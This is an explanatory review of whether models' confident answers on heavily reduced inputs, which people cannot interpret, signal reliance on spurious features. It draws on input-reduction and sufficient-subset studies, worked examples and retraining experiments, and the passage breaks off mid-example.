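# Does human-model disagreement on minimal evidence predict reliance on spurious features?

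## What is being compared, and why might disagreement be a warning?

Machine learning models learn to label images and texts by picking up whatever predicts the right label in their training examples, including features that have little to do with the task. To find out what a model uses, researchers can delete most of an input, check whether the model still gives the same answer, and show people what remains. Sometimes the model answers confidently while people can't tell what they are looking at. This mismatch may mean that the model depends on something that will cause errors on data unlike its training examples, but reaching that conclusion takes several steps, each of which can fail.

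A well-known case comes from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which a model reads a paragraph and marks the words that answer a question about it. One paragraph says that John Jacob Astor IV invested $100,000 in 1899 so that Nikola Tesla could develop a new lighting system, but Tesla spent the money on his Colorado Springs experiments. The question is "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) deleted words from the question that seemed to matter little to the model, one at a time, as long as its answer stayed the same. When only the word "did" was left, the model still correctly marked "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence had risen from 0.78 to 0.91.

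The paragraph stayed the same and only the question got shorter. A person who sees the two sentences about Tesla and the question "did" can still guess the answer, and might be right. But they can't work out what the question was, and most people would admit to guessing. So the comparison covers how confident people and models are, and what grounds they have for that confidence, as well as whether they answer correctly.

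### Remnants and who can read them

The one-word question with its paragraph is a stripped input, meaning an input with some of its words, pixels or fields removed. The minimal evidence for an observer, which can be a person or a model, is the smallest stripped input on which the observer still gives its original answer.

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines minimal evidence precisely for models. Let f(x) be the model's confidence in its answer on the input x. Let x_S be a copy of x that keeps the values of the features in a set S and replaces all the others with a neutral filler, such as their average values over the data. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set S for which f(x_S) ≥ τ, where the experimenter chooses the threshold τ. A large input has too many subsets to try them all, so the procedure masks features one at a time, always choosing the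 one whose removal lowers confidence least, and then builds the subset from the features that lasted longest. It then masks that subset too and searches again, because a decision can rest on several separate pieces of evidence, each sufficient by itself.

Human-model disagreement arises when a person and a model see the same stripped input and only one of them can still give the answer. For example, the model can answer from the single word "did" when people cannot. The reverse also happens, as when people still recognize the object in a stripped picture after the model no longer does.

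Which of these disagreements an experiment finds depends a good deal on whether the minimal images were chosen to suit people or machines. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) revisited earlier experiments in which researchers cropped photographs, or lowered their resolution, until more than half of the participants could no longer name the object. At the final reduction, people's success rate fell by 0.71 on average, while that of machine vision algorithms fell by only 0.14. The earlier researchers concluded that the machines lacked features on which human vision depends. Funke and colleagues then let a neural network choose its own smallest recognizable crops, and its confidence in the right label dropped by 0.99 at the final crop. People do badly on crops that suit a machine, so a search for crops that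 a model can still recognize will probably return many that people cannot, however good the model is.

Disagreement is a warning when the model is confident about an input that baffles people, because the model may be using features it should not. If people succeed where the model fails, the model lacks something they have, which is a different problem.

### Why a baffling remnant looks like bad news

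The worry is about spurious features, but "spurious" has more than one meaning. In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if it comes from coincidence or a third factor rather than a causal link between them. Machine learning researchers use the term more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that used a causal definition. They found that 44 percent objected to correlations that fail to generalize to unseen data, 36 percent to those irrelevant to the task, 28 percent to harmful ones, and 18 percent to those a human would not use. A paper could fall into more than one of these categories.

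The last usage defines a spurious feature as one that people would not use, so any remnant that baffles people is spurious by definition and there is nothing left to find out. The question stays open under a definition closer to the one in *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), which describes spurious correlations as features "useful in the training data but unreliable in general". In that sense, a spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but may not predict it elsewhere.

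Grass is the standard example of a spurious feature. Most photographs of cows show them in pastures, so a model can learn to find cows by finding grass. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran a commercial image tagger on a cow in an alpine pasture, and it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two pictures of cows on a beach, "cow" was not among its top five labels. The move from pastures to beaches is a distribution shift, a change between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on. Researchers call the later data out-of-distribution. Shifts can also be much smaller. In the same paper, a classifier of wildlife photographs from fixed cameras had an error rate of 19 percent at the camera sites in its training data and 41 percent at new sites in the same region.

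Ordinary tests miss reliance on spurious features because the test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that sorts drawings of stars and moons. The network could use shape, the number of white pixels or the object's position in the frame, and all three rules score equally well as long as the stars and moons appear in their usual positions and sizes. To tell the rules apart, somebody has to think of data on which they would give different answers, and then collect it.

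Testing a model on stripped inputs requires neither photographs of beaches nor a suspicion that beaches are the problem. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) cite a cancer classifier that scored well on its benchmark but based its decisions on rulers, which appear in pictures when dermatologists already suspect cancer. If someone had found that the ruler's pixels alone were enough for a confident diagnosis, the fault would have been obvious. Carter, Jain and colleagues study stripped images in which people recognize nothing, not even a ruler. They write that such patterns "portend potential model fragility in real-world deployment", although they grant that the patterns are real regularities of the benchmark data.

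### Four steps from disagreement to failure

Spelled out, the warning is an argument with four steps:

1. The model decides from the remnant. The few words or pixels left over are enough for a confident answer.
2. The model relies on that same evidence when it sees the full input.
3. The evidence is not properly tied to the label.
4. The tie breaks on new data.

Running a model on stripped inputs and measuring its confidence shows directly that what remains is enough for the model to make a prediction. If people cannot identify the label from the same inputs, that is evidence that what remains has no proper connection to the label. The test does not directly show whether the model uses the same evidence when it has the full input, or whether the correlation between that evidence and the label will stop holding, so those claims need separate evidence.

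Finding out what the model uses on the full input means explaining its output. A rationale is the part of an input that a person or a method marks as the reason for a label. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets with rationales that people marked, point out that a rationale should be enough to support the label but may leave out other supporting evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. An explanation can be either one without being the other. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

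In these terms, a baffling remnant is an implausible rationale, but it is a warning only if it is also faithful. The word "did" is a highly implausible reason for answering "Colorado Springs experiments", and it may be unfaithful as well. With the whole question in view, the model could have used "spend" and "money", and its answer to "did" might only show what it does when almost all of the question is gone. Feng and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to overconfidence, saying the models had never learned to become less sure on inputs that fit no label. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, which researchers approach through proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

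When people can't guess the label from a feature alone, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the feature is unrelated to the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares two features that researchers have called spurious: the director's name in a film review, and the word "not" in tasks where a model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Changing the director's name doesn't change the review's verdict on the film, so a model shouldn't use it. Removing "not" can remove the contradiction, so even an ideal reader has to use the word, though it isn't enough to decide the answer by itself. People who see only "Spielberg" can't judge the review, and people who see only "not" can't judge the contradiction, so their failure doesn't show whether a model should ignore the feature or use it.

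Even a feature with no causal link to the label can keep predicting it. Bell and Wang give the example of moonlight and tides. Neither causes the other, but both follow the phase of the moon, so a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well. Whether a correlation breaks down also depends on which new data are considered. Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely specify this, and if a feature had to remain predictive under every conceivable change in the data, every feature would count as spurious.

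### Two models, a cow and some grass

A small example shows the difference between what is enough for a model and what the model relies on. Suppose two models score photographs and answer "cow" whenever the score is above 2. Model A gives 3 points for a cow and 3 for grass, while Model B gives 1 point for a cow and 3 for grass.

| Picture | Model A | Model B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 6, "cow" | 4, "cow" | Cow |
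| Grass only, the rest masked | 3, "cow" | 3, "cow" | Cannot tell |
| Cow only, the rest masked | 3, "cow" | 1, not "cow" | Cow |
| Cow on a beach | 3, "cow" | 1, not "cow" | Cow |
| Empty meadow | 3, "cow" | 3, "cow" | No cow |

Models A and B perform equally well on ordinary pictures of cows in pastures. When a tester masks the cow and leaves the grass, both models still answer "cow" with a score of 3, while people cannot say what was in the picture. By this measure, A and B disagree with people equally. Yet only A is right when the cow is on a beach, and both are wrong when the meadow is empty.

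Grass is sufficient for both models but necessary only for B. Masking the grass in the original picture lowers each model's score by 3 points. A drops from 6 to 3 and still answers "cow", while B drops from 4 to 1 and does not. A therefore has two sufficient input subsets, the cow alone and the grass alone, while B has only the grass. Because the cow and the grass contribute equally to A's score, a search that stops at the first subset could return either one. If it returns the grass, the result does not distinguish A from B.

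Grass supplies half of A's score on an ordinary picture, so in that sense A does rely on it. But A would give the same answer without the grass, and whether A is right about a beach picture depends only on its answer.

The grass-only picture predicts the mistake in the empty meadow because both pictures contain the same thing and so get the same score. This mistake has real counterparts. Geirhos and colleagues mention that a network might label a green, hilly landscape without any animals as a herd of grazing sheep. The mistake on the beach is different because it comes from missing grass. The remnant that would have exposed this problem is the cow by itself, which people recognize and B does not. The warning leaves out disagreement in this direction.

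The harm from this shared weakness depends on what the new data contain. If every picture shows a cow on a beach, A gets them all right and B gets them all wrong. If every picture shows an empty meadow, both models get them all wrong. In either case, the grass-only test gave the same result for A and B.

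## What happens when words or pixels are removed until people cannot answer?

In the example of the cow and the grass, the tester chose what to mask. Most experiments leave that choice to a search program, which looks for a small part of the input that still gets the same answer from the model. The best-known results come from input reduction, which deletes words from a text, and the search for sufficient input subsets, which masks pixels or other features.

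### Deleting words

Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on three tasks, with one neural network for each. On SQuAD, they shortened only the question, as in the Tesla example. In SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). They shortened only the hypothesis. In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a question about a picture, and they shortened the question.

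The search needs a measure of how much each word matters. Let y be the model's answer to the intact input, and f(y | x) its confidence in that answer on the input x. If x₋ᵢ is the same input without word i, the importance of that word is

g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ).

A word has high importance if confidence falls when it goes. If confidence rises, its importance is negative.

Calculating each word's importance directly requires running the model once for every word, and then again after every deletion. Feng and colleagues instead estimated importance from the model's gradient. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the gradient measures how fast the model's confidence would change if each of those numbers changed slightly. Multiplying the embedding and the gradient entry by entry and adding up the products estimates the word's importance. One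 forward and one backward pass through the network produces the estimates for all the words at once, and in these experiments this method picked the same words for removal as the full calculation.

The procedure is then a loop:

1. Estimate the importance of every word that is left.
2. Delete the least important one.
3. Run the model on the shortened input.
4. If the answer is the same, go back to step 1. If it has changed, stop and keep the previous version.

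A search that always deletes the least important word can miss shorter remnants, so Feng and colleagues added a beam search, which follows several shortened versions in parallel. At each step it can delete any of the k least important words. With L words left, k is max(1, min(5, L − 3)), so the choice narrows from at most five words to one as the text gets shorter. The average SQuAD question shrank to 2.3 words, the average SNLI hypothesis to 1.5 and the average visual question to 2.3.

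In one SQuAD paragraph, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility before the Super Bowl, while the Broncos practiced at Stanford University. The table shows a question about the Broncos as words are removed from it. The model answers "Stanford University" every time, and the last two columns give its confidence in where the answer starts and ends.

| Word just removed | Question left | Start | End |
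|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Broncos | Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| the | Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| for | Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Bowl | Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| the | Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Where | did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 |

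The first deletion makes the question unanswerable, because it removes the team's name and the two teams practiced in different places. The model's confidence barely changes until "Where" is removed, then drops by about half. The procedure keeps deleting words anyway, because it checks only whether the answer has changed. Overall, confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on the visual questions, so a drop this large was not typical.

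The first deletion is probably more informative about the model than the last one. "Did practice Super?" is unlike any question the model met in training, so its answer may reveal little about how it handles ordinary questions. The second row of the table removes only one word from the original question, the word a person would need most. Perhaps the model answered the original question by matching "Where did ... practice" to "practiced at", without using the team's name. But it might also use the name when it is there and rely on the verb when it isn't, just as Model A could recognize a cow with or without grass. Asking the intact question about the Panthers would help distinguish these possibilities, because a model that still answered "Stanford University" would be ignoring the name.

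The later steps are also hard to trust because the loop remeasures importance after each deletion, and the ranking can change abruptly. In a question about which company won a free advertisement in a QuickBooks contest, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step. After the search deleted "QuickBooks", "advertisement" became the least important word, so the search deleted it next. After a few such reversals, the remaining words may not be the ones that mattered in the full question.

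### Masking pixels

A sufficient input subset must meet a stricter condition than a reduced question, because the model's confidence must also stay at or above a threshold τ. Carter and colleagues studied overinterpretation, in which a model confidently classifies inputs from features that mean nothing to people. They set τ at 0.99 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, and at 0.9 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes.

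The search, known as backward selection, repeatedly masks the least important remaining pixel until the whole image is masked, then restores pixels in reverse order until confidence reaches the threshold τ. Stopping the first time confidence fell below τ would be quicker but could return a subset that is much too large, because confidence can recover as more pixels are masked. Carter and colleagues, who introduced the method, proved that removing any single pixel from the result makes confidence fall below τ, though a smaller subset that the search missed may still exist.

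The method can also return meaningful subsets when a model has learned the right evidence. The same paper applied it to networks that predict whether a protein will bind to a stretch of DNA, using 422 datasets for which biologists already knew the binding patterns. The subsets matched those patterns more closely than the output of the other explanation methods tested.

The cost grows with the square of the number of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and takes 30 to 60 seconds. An ImageNet picture at the size used here has 89,401, which would mean about 4 billion runs of the network for one subset. For these pictures, Carter and colleagues developed a faster version called Batched Gradient SIS. Let M be a grid with a 1 for every masked pixel and a 0 for every other, so that x ⊙ (1 − M) is the image with the masked pixels blanked out. The program calculates

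∇_M f(x ⊙ (1 − M)),

which estimates, for every pixel at once, how confidence would change if that pixel were masked. It masks the 100 pixels with the highest values, meaning those the model seems to need least, and then recalculates. About 900 rounds clear the whole picture. The program then restores the batches in reverse order and checks the model's real confidence as it goes, so the final subset is certain to be sufficient, though it may be larger than one from the slow search.

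For three networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average subset at 99 percent confidence covered between 2.2 and 2.5 percent of the image, or roughly 25 pixels. For Inception v3, a widely used ImageNet network, the average subset at 90 percent confidence covered 9 percent of the image. Some of its subsets lay mostly outside the object. The subset for a pizza lay along the plate and the table behind it, and the subset for a traffic light consisted of sky. The subset for a giant panda included bamboo, which may be a background cue for pandas as grass is for cows.

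The location of the pixels depends partly on how the program searches for them. For one CIFAR-10 network, the subsets clustered along the bottom edge of the image. When Carter and colleagues made the program break ties at random, the cluster moved toward the center, and the new subsets were also sufficient for the network's prediction.

### What people made of the remnants

Feng and colleagues tested crowd workers on 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group saw the intact inputs and another saw the reduced ones. In a second test, workers saw the original next to two shortened versions of equal length, one from input reduction and one with words deleted at random, and said which shortened version they preferred. The SQuAD figures in the first two columns are F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the marked words and the correct answer. The other figures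 are percentages.

| Task | People, intact input | People, reduced input | Preferred it to random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7 |
| Visual questions | 76.1 | 40.6 | 61.6 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 42.3 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 49.9 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.6 |

People were far less accurate on reduced SQuAD and visual questions than on the originals, and mostly had no clear preference for model-selected words over random ones. The SNLI results are harder to interpret. Accuracy fell sharply for entailment, moderately for contradiction and hardly at all for neutral pairs, where people had often disagreed with the official label even before words were removed.

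Part of this pattern could come from guessing. If people had learned nothing from the fragments and chosen among the three labels by habit, their scores on the three classes would add up to about 100, whichever label they favored. Favoring "contradiction", for example, would raise the score on that class and lower the others. The actual scores add up to 141, compared with 208 for intact sentences, so people got some information from the fragments. But because some correct answers could be guesses, the 60.6 percent score on contradictions doesn't mean that people could recognize most contradictions from a word or two.

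In one SNLI example, the premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the original hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street". Input reduction cut the hypothesis to "dancing", and the model still answered "contradiction" with a confidence of 0.71. A person would have good reason to say that the premise entails "dancing". A reduced input that supports a different answer from the model's is stronger grounds for suspicion than one that supports no answer.

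In a smaller experiment with images, Carter and colleagues asked four volunteers to sort 100 CIFAR-10 images, ten from each class, into the ten classes. The networks had classified all of these images correctly with at least 99 percent confidence. The volunteers saw all 100 images first with 5 percent of the pixels, then with 30 percent and finally with 50 percent, always the pixels that had lasted longest in backward selection. Their average accuracy was 19.2, 40.0 and 68.2 percent, respectively, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. Carter and colleagues suggest that color helped people a little, since blue pixels often mean an airplane, a ship or a bird.

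The three networks scored between 92 and 95 percent with 5 percent of the pixels, about as well as with the full images. The volunteers took a slightly different test. The networks' figures cover the whole test set of 10,000 images, while the volunteers saw 100 that the networks found easy. The pixels the volunteers saw were also selected using earlier versions of the networks. For human accuracy on full images, Carter and colleagues use a figure of about 94 percent from someone else's earlier exercise, not from these volunteers. These differences are unlikely to account for a gap of more than 70 points between the networks and the volunteers, but they make its exact size uncertain.

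In both experiments, the models scored high largely because of how the remaining words or pixels were chosen. Feng and colleagues started with examples that the model got right and accepted only deletions that left its answer unchanged, so its accuracy on the reduced examples had to be 100 percent. Backward selection likewise keeps the pixels that best preserve the network's decision. The experiments show that the models need very little of the input and that people can't do much with what remains. They don't show that machines are generally better at reading fragments, since the image networks scored 10 percent, no better than chance, when given a random 5 percent of the pixels. People didn't get to choose their own pixels, and the crops that Funke and colleagues studied suggest that the choice matters a lot.

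The volunteers also saw no training images, masked or unmasked, whereas the networks had learned from tens of thousands of labeled ones. And the volunteers had to pick one of the ten classes even when they had no idea, so a lucky guess counts the same as recognition, and the scores don't directly measure how sure people felt. This matters because the warning depends on the model being confident about images that people know they can't identify.

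When people choose the evidence, the model can fail. Carter and colleagues had a network rate the aroma of beers from written reviews, and compared its rating of a whole review with its rating of only the sentences that a human annotator had marked as being about aroma. Those sentences were often not enough to preserve the network's decision, so it was apparently relying on other parts of the review. The comparison suggested this without a search for reduced inputs that people can't make sense of.

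The main limitation of these studies is that they cover too few models to show whether disagreement predicts failure. Feng and colleagues measured human accuracy for one model per task, and the image study pooled volunteers' results on remnants from three networks into a single score. Testing whether models that disagree more with people also fail more would require many models, with a disagreement score and a test on new data for each.

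### Did fine-tuning fix the model or only its confidence?

Feng and colleagues tried to train the problem away. They ran input reduction on the training examples, collected the shortest remnants x̃, and trained the model further to maximize

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃)).

The first sum rewards correct answers on intact inputs. The second rewards uncertainty about remnants, because H, the entropy of the model's output, is highest when the model spreads its confidence evenly over all possible answers. The weight λ sets how much the second sum counts.

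| Task | Model accuracy, before and after | Average words left, before and after | People on remnants, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.4 → 78.0 | 2.3 → 5.0 | 31.7 → 51.6 |
| SNLI | 85.7 → 85.7 | 1.5 → 2.2 | entailment 27.7 → 32.4; contradiction 60.6 → 63.9; neutral 52.7 → 50.5 |
| Visual questions | 61.6 → 61.5 | 2.3 → 2.9 | 40.6 → 51.9 |

The question about Tesla and Astor's money had earlier shrunk to "did". Now it shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", which the model answered with a confidence of 0.52. The model's accuracy on intact inputs hardly changed on any task.

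The model may still rely on bad evidence and have learned only to be unsure when most of the input is missing. For example, Model B can't find a cow without grass. If it is taught to be unsure whenever most of a picture is missing, it will pass the grass-only test but still miss the cow on the beach. Steady accuracy on ordinary test questions doesn't show whether a model has stopped relying on spurious features, because those tests don't detect such reliance.

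Some of the results do suggest a deeper change. Longer remnants are naturally easier to read, but people's preference for the model's words over equally many random ones also rose on SQuAD, from 53.7 to 62.8 percent, though it stayed at about 62 percent on visual questions. When Feng and colleagues repeated the training with randomly shortened inputs of the same length, the reduced examples did not get longer. Training the model to be less confident on short inputs in general was therefore not enough, and it had to be trained on the particular fragments that had fooled it. But all of these measurements use fragments, so they don't show whether the model handles intact questions differently. Asking it a question about the Panthers before and after the extra training would have been a more direct test.

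Later work on stronger language models makes the shallow reading more plausible. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) damaged sentences in nine ways, such as sorting the words alphabetically or dropping the less important half. They tested models from the BERT family, which learn from large amounts of general text before training on a particular task. People chose the right label for 35 percent of 450 damaged sentence pairs from an inference task like SNLI, which is close to guessing among three labels, compared with 77 percent for intact pairs. On MNLI, a more varied dataset of the same kind, the model RoBERTa gave the same answer as for the intact versions on 79 percent of the alphabetically sorted hypotheses and 69 percent of those with half the words dropped. Eleven models of different designs and sizes behaved similarly, and the larger versions were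 slightly worse.

Gupta and colleagues then tried three standard methods for making a model's confidence match its accuracy. The methods worked on normal sentences but made almost no difference on damaged ones. Carter and colleagues saw much the same with images. After they corrected the confidence of two of their networks, the average subset grew only from 2.4 to 2.9 percent of the image for one and from 2.5 to 3.5 percent for the other. So the overconfidence that Feng and colleagues blamed is not just a general tendency to be too sure, because an overall adjustment to confidence would have fixed that.

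Training RoBERTa for high entropy on damaged sentences worked, lowering its agreement with its original answers to an average of 35 percent, though in some cases its accuracy on normal sentences dropped by more than a point. The simplest remedy worked best. Gupta and colleagues added an "invalid" label and trained the model to use it on damaged examples. The model then labeled 97 percent of damaged MNLI inputs invalid, while its accuracy on normal ones fell from 87.3 to 85.4 percent. A model can evidently learn to reject nonsense while handling sensible text about as well as before, and this training doesn't require it to use better evidence. Longer remnants after fine-tuning are therefore weak evidence that a model has dropped its spurious features.

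### Models that can decline to answer

The classifiers in the early experiments had to label every input. They might have given fewer confident answers to nonsense if they could have declined to answer.

Halbe (2020), in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, tested this on a dataset of photographs and questions from blind people. Many of the questions have no answer because the picture is blurred or shows the wrong thing, so models learn "unanswerable" as a response. One model, Pythia, gave that response to 58 percent of the intact questions and to 72 percent after input reduction had removed about half the words. Halbe counts this as robustness, but Pythia also called 97 percent of questions unanswerable when they began with the harmless words "in not many words" and "what is the answer to". The model therefore seems to have answered "unanswerable" partly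 because the wording was unusual.

Today's chat models can say that something is missing. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) deleted whole classes of words from the questions in five standard benchmarks and tested eight models on what remained. On GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems, GPT-5.4 solved 90.8 percent of the intact problems. It solved 82.8 percent without articles, prepositions and similar small words, 41.5 percent with only nouns, verbs and numbers, and 18.9 percent with only nouns and numbers. It solved 1.1 percent when only the first 15 of those nouns and numbers remained, but at that level it also had to answer within 20 tokens (words or parts of words), which leaves little room for arithmetic.

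With only nouns and numbers left, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 5 to 7 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing. Such low scores suggest that most replies contained no yes or no that the scoring program could read. The replies may have been requests for the missing question, or may have been cut off by the length limit that Adeyemi and colleagues set. In either case, the models behaved differently from the classifiers that kept answering "contradiction" with one word left.

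That doesn't show that current models are free of the problem. The filter deleted words by grammatical class, whereas input reduction searches for the particular words a model can do without, so it might still find short, baffling questions that GPT-5.4 answers correctly. The experiment also had no human judges, so it measured only the models' tolerance for missing words, not their disagreement with people.

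Other researchers do search for expendable text, mainly to save money. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) scores each token of a prompt by its influence on the model and drops the least influential. Across four language tasks, most models did as well with 20 percent of the prompt gone, but people can usually read a text with a fifth of its words missing too. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) used an automatic search to shorten prompts that contain worked examples for the model to imitate. The search removed 65 percent of the characters on average without changing the content of the output, with cuts of up to 87 percent for Llama-3.3-70B and less for smaller models. Such deep cuts resemble input reduction, but they may mainly reflect how repetitive the prompts were, since a capable model, like a capable person, can often do a task without being shown examples first.

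Several recent experiments with images found the opposite disagreement, in which people recognize what models cannot. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested 50 people and more than 1,000 models on recognizing objects from fragments of their outlines. People did well even with few fragments, while most models scored barely above chance. Only models trained on about 5 billion images came close to human performance. In *GestaltBench* (2026), 11 models that handle both images and text recognized 74 to 81 percent of ordinary reference images, but only 0 to 47 percent of objects formed by patterns of symbols. Because these experiments measure abilities that models lack, they can't show whether models give confident answers to input that people find meaningless. The outline study does, however, compare far more models than the older experiments did.

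Whether people do better than a model can also depend on the model. *Semantic Apertures* (2026) used composite pictures, in which an object competes with other visual content, and gave people and models the same ten options. On 498 of these pictures, people chose correctly 69.9 percent of the time, gpt-6-luna 51.6 percent and gemini-3.8-flash 79.3 percent. It would therefore be misleading to treat one model as representative of all models, though this was not a test of minimal evidence because nothing was missing from the pictures.

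It is fairer to choose which parts of an image to hide without using either people's or models' responses. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) covers about a third of each of 200 photographs with a black patch, in three different positions. Models and sixty workers describe the covered photographs, and no worker sees the same scene twice. Comparing each description with one of the uncovered photograph shows which regions mattered to people and which to the model. Because most of the scene stays visible, the results should also be better evidence of how a model treats an ordinary picture than its response to 25 scattered pixels.

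## Are the leftover patterns in the data, or produced by the test?

Carter and colleagues took networks trained on complete photographs and had them classify about 25 pixels on a blank background. The networks' confident answers may come from regularities in the photographs that people overlook, or the test itself may produce them. Masking creates inputs unlike the training data, the search keeps pixels that happen to suit one network, and people then have to classify the image from those pixels alone. If these effects explain most of the disagreement between people and networks, the disagreement is weak evidence that the networks rely on spurious features.

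### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Feng and colleagues regard their reduced questions as "rubbish examples", a term from earlier research on image classifiers. A rubbish example is an input that a model classifies with high confidence, even though a person would immediately say it belongs to no class. Models sometimes classify even pure noise this confidently. On this account, input reduction turns a sensible question into rubbish one word at a time. Ordinary training doesn't penalize a confident answer to a question like "did", so the model's confidence at the end doesn't measure how much evidence the last word contains.

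One possible cause is overfitting, since late in training a model can become more certain without becoming more accurate. To check this, Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on copies of their SQuAD model saved after each pass through the training data. The earlier copies gave similar results, so stopping training sooner would not have solved the problem.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, examine what such confidence can tell us. They use a measure called sufficiency. If ŷ is the model's answer to the full input x, and x_e is the same input with only the words in the set e left, then

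sufficiency = f(ŷ | x) − f(ŷ | x_e).

A value of zero means that the remnant preserves all of the model's confidence, and a negative value means that confidence rises.

Hase and colleagues say the clearest earlier objection came from Hooker and colleagues, who pointed out that a model may do worse on masked inputs because it has lost information or because the data is unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues think this doesn't go far enough. They say that for one particular trained model, the masking clearly caused the change in output. Their objection is that people wrongly expect the result to reflect what the model learned from its data, which it may not do for masked inputs.

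Their example is a language model that learns to label single words as positive or negative. To measure how much a word matters, a tester replaces it with a mask symbol and sees how the output changes. But the symbol never appeared in the training examples for this task, so the model's output for it depends largely on arbitrary factors, such as the random numbers from which training started. These factors affect every importance score, as well as the model's confidence in its label for a sentence made up mostly of mask symbols.

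Hase and colleagues propose making masked inputs familiar to the model during training. For each training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5 to 50 percent of the words, chosen at random. This gives the model a chance to learn what a few remaining words predict. It lowered accuracy on ordinary test examples by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

Training models on masked inputs made a large difference on SNLI. Hase and colleagues had a program try about a thousand random selections of words per example and keep the best, then averaged the results over remnants of 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent. The best remnants raised confidence by 1.5 points on average in ordinary models, but lowered it by 15.4 points in models trained on masked inputs. So part of the apparent sufficiency of small remnants came from the models' unfamiliarity with masking, though probably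 not all of it, because a model that loses 15 points can still be fairly confident. On four tasks with longer documents, where the program never removed the question or claim, the same training changed the result by less than five points.

In images, unfamiliarity also has the opposite effect. The CIFAR-10 networks could only guess when given a random 5 percent of the pixels, but new networks that Carter and colleagues trained on images reduced in this way scored between 50 and 54 percent. The pixels therefore contained useful information that the original networks could not use. On ImageNet, with a random 10 percent of the pixels, the original Inception v3 classified 0.75 percent of the images correctly, while a retrained one classified 64.5 percent correctly.

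Masking can therefore make a network confident without good evidence, or stop it from using good evidence. Either way, the network's response to a heavily masked image is a poor guide to its response to a complete one.

A confidence threshold of 0.99 can evidently mean quite different things for different networks, so comparing the sizes of their sufficient subsets may be misleading. Correcting the confidence of two of Carter and colleagues' networks made their subsets only slightly larger. But the third, VGG16, was at least 99 percent confident on 9,048 of the 10,000 test images before the correction and on only 23 afterwards. The average subset for those 23 images covered 8.3 percent of the picture, up from 2.2 percent. Subsets also grew when Carter and colleagues blanked out a random fifth of the pixels during training and testing, which fits the idea that the networks' unfamiliarity with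 missing pixels was part of the problem.

### Retraining on the remnants

Retraining can also test the rubbish account. If the selected pixels contain no real information about the class, a new network trained on those pixels alone should do badly on new images. This network has seen only masked images, so they are no longer unfamiliar to it.

Carter and colleagues reduced every CIFAR-10 training and test image to the 5 percent of pixels (51 per image) that lasted longest in backward selection. They then trained new ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16 networks on the reduced training images. These networks scored 92.5, 95.0 and 92.6 percent on the reduced test images. Networks of the same designs that used complete images scored 92.5, 95.2 and 93.7 percent, so the reduction lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points.

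Carter and colleagues kept 10 percent of the pixels in each ImageNet image and trained a new Inception v3 on them. It reached 71.4 percent accuracy, compared with 77.2 percent for the original model on full images. They concluded that the selected pixels contain real statistical signals that hold for the benchmark's test images as well as its training images.

The experiment rules out one version of the rubbish account, in which the remnants are only noise, because a network can't learn to classify new images from noise. But the signal it learns may not have been in the photographs in that form. The network that selected the pixels had already classified the whole image, so its choice of pixels may encode that classification.

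### How a choice of pixels can reveal the answer

Suppose a picture has five pixels, each either bright or dark. Day pictures have three bright pixels and two dark ones, night pictures have the reverse, and the two kinds are equally common. A network adds 1 for each bright pixel, subtracts 1 for each dark pixel and counts masked pixels as 0. It outputs "day" if the total is positive and "night" if it is negative.

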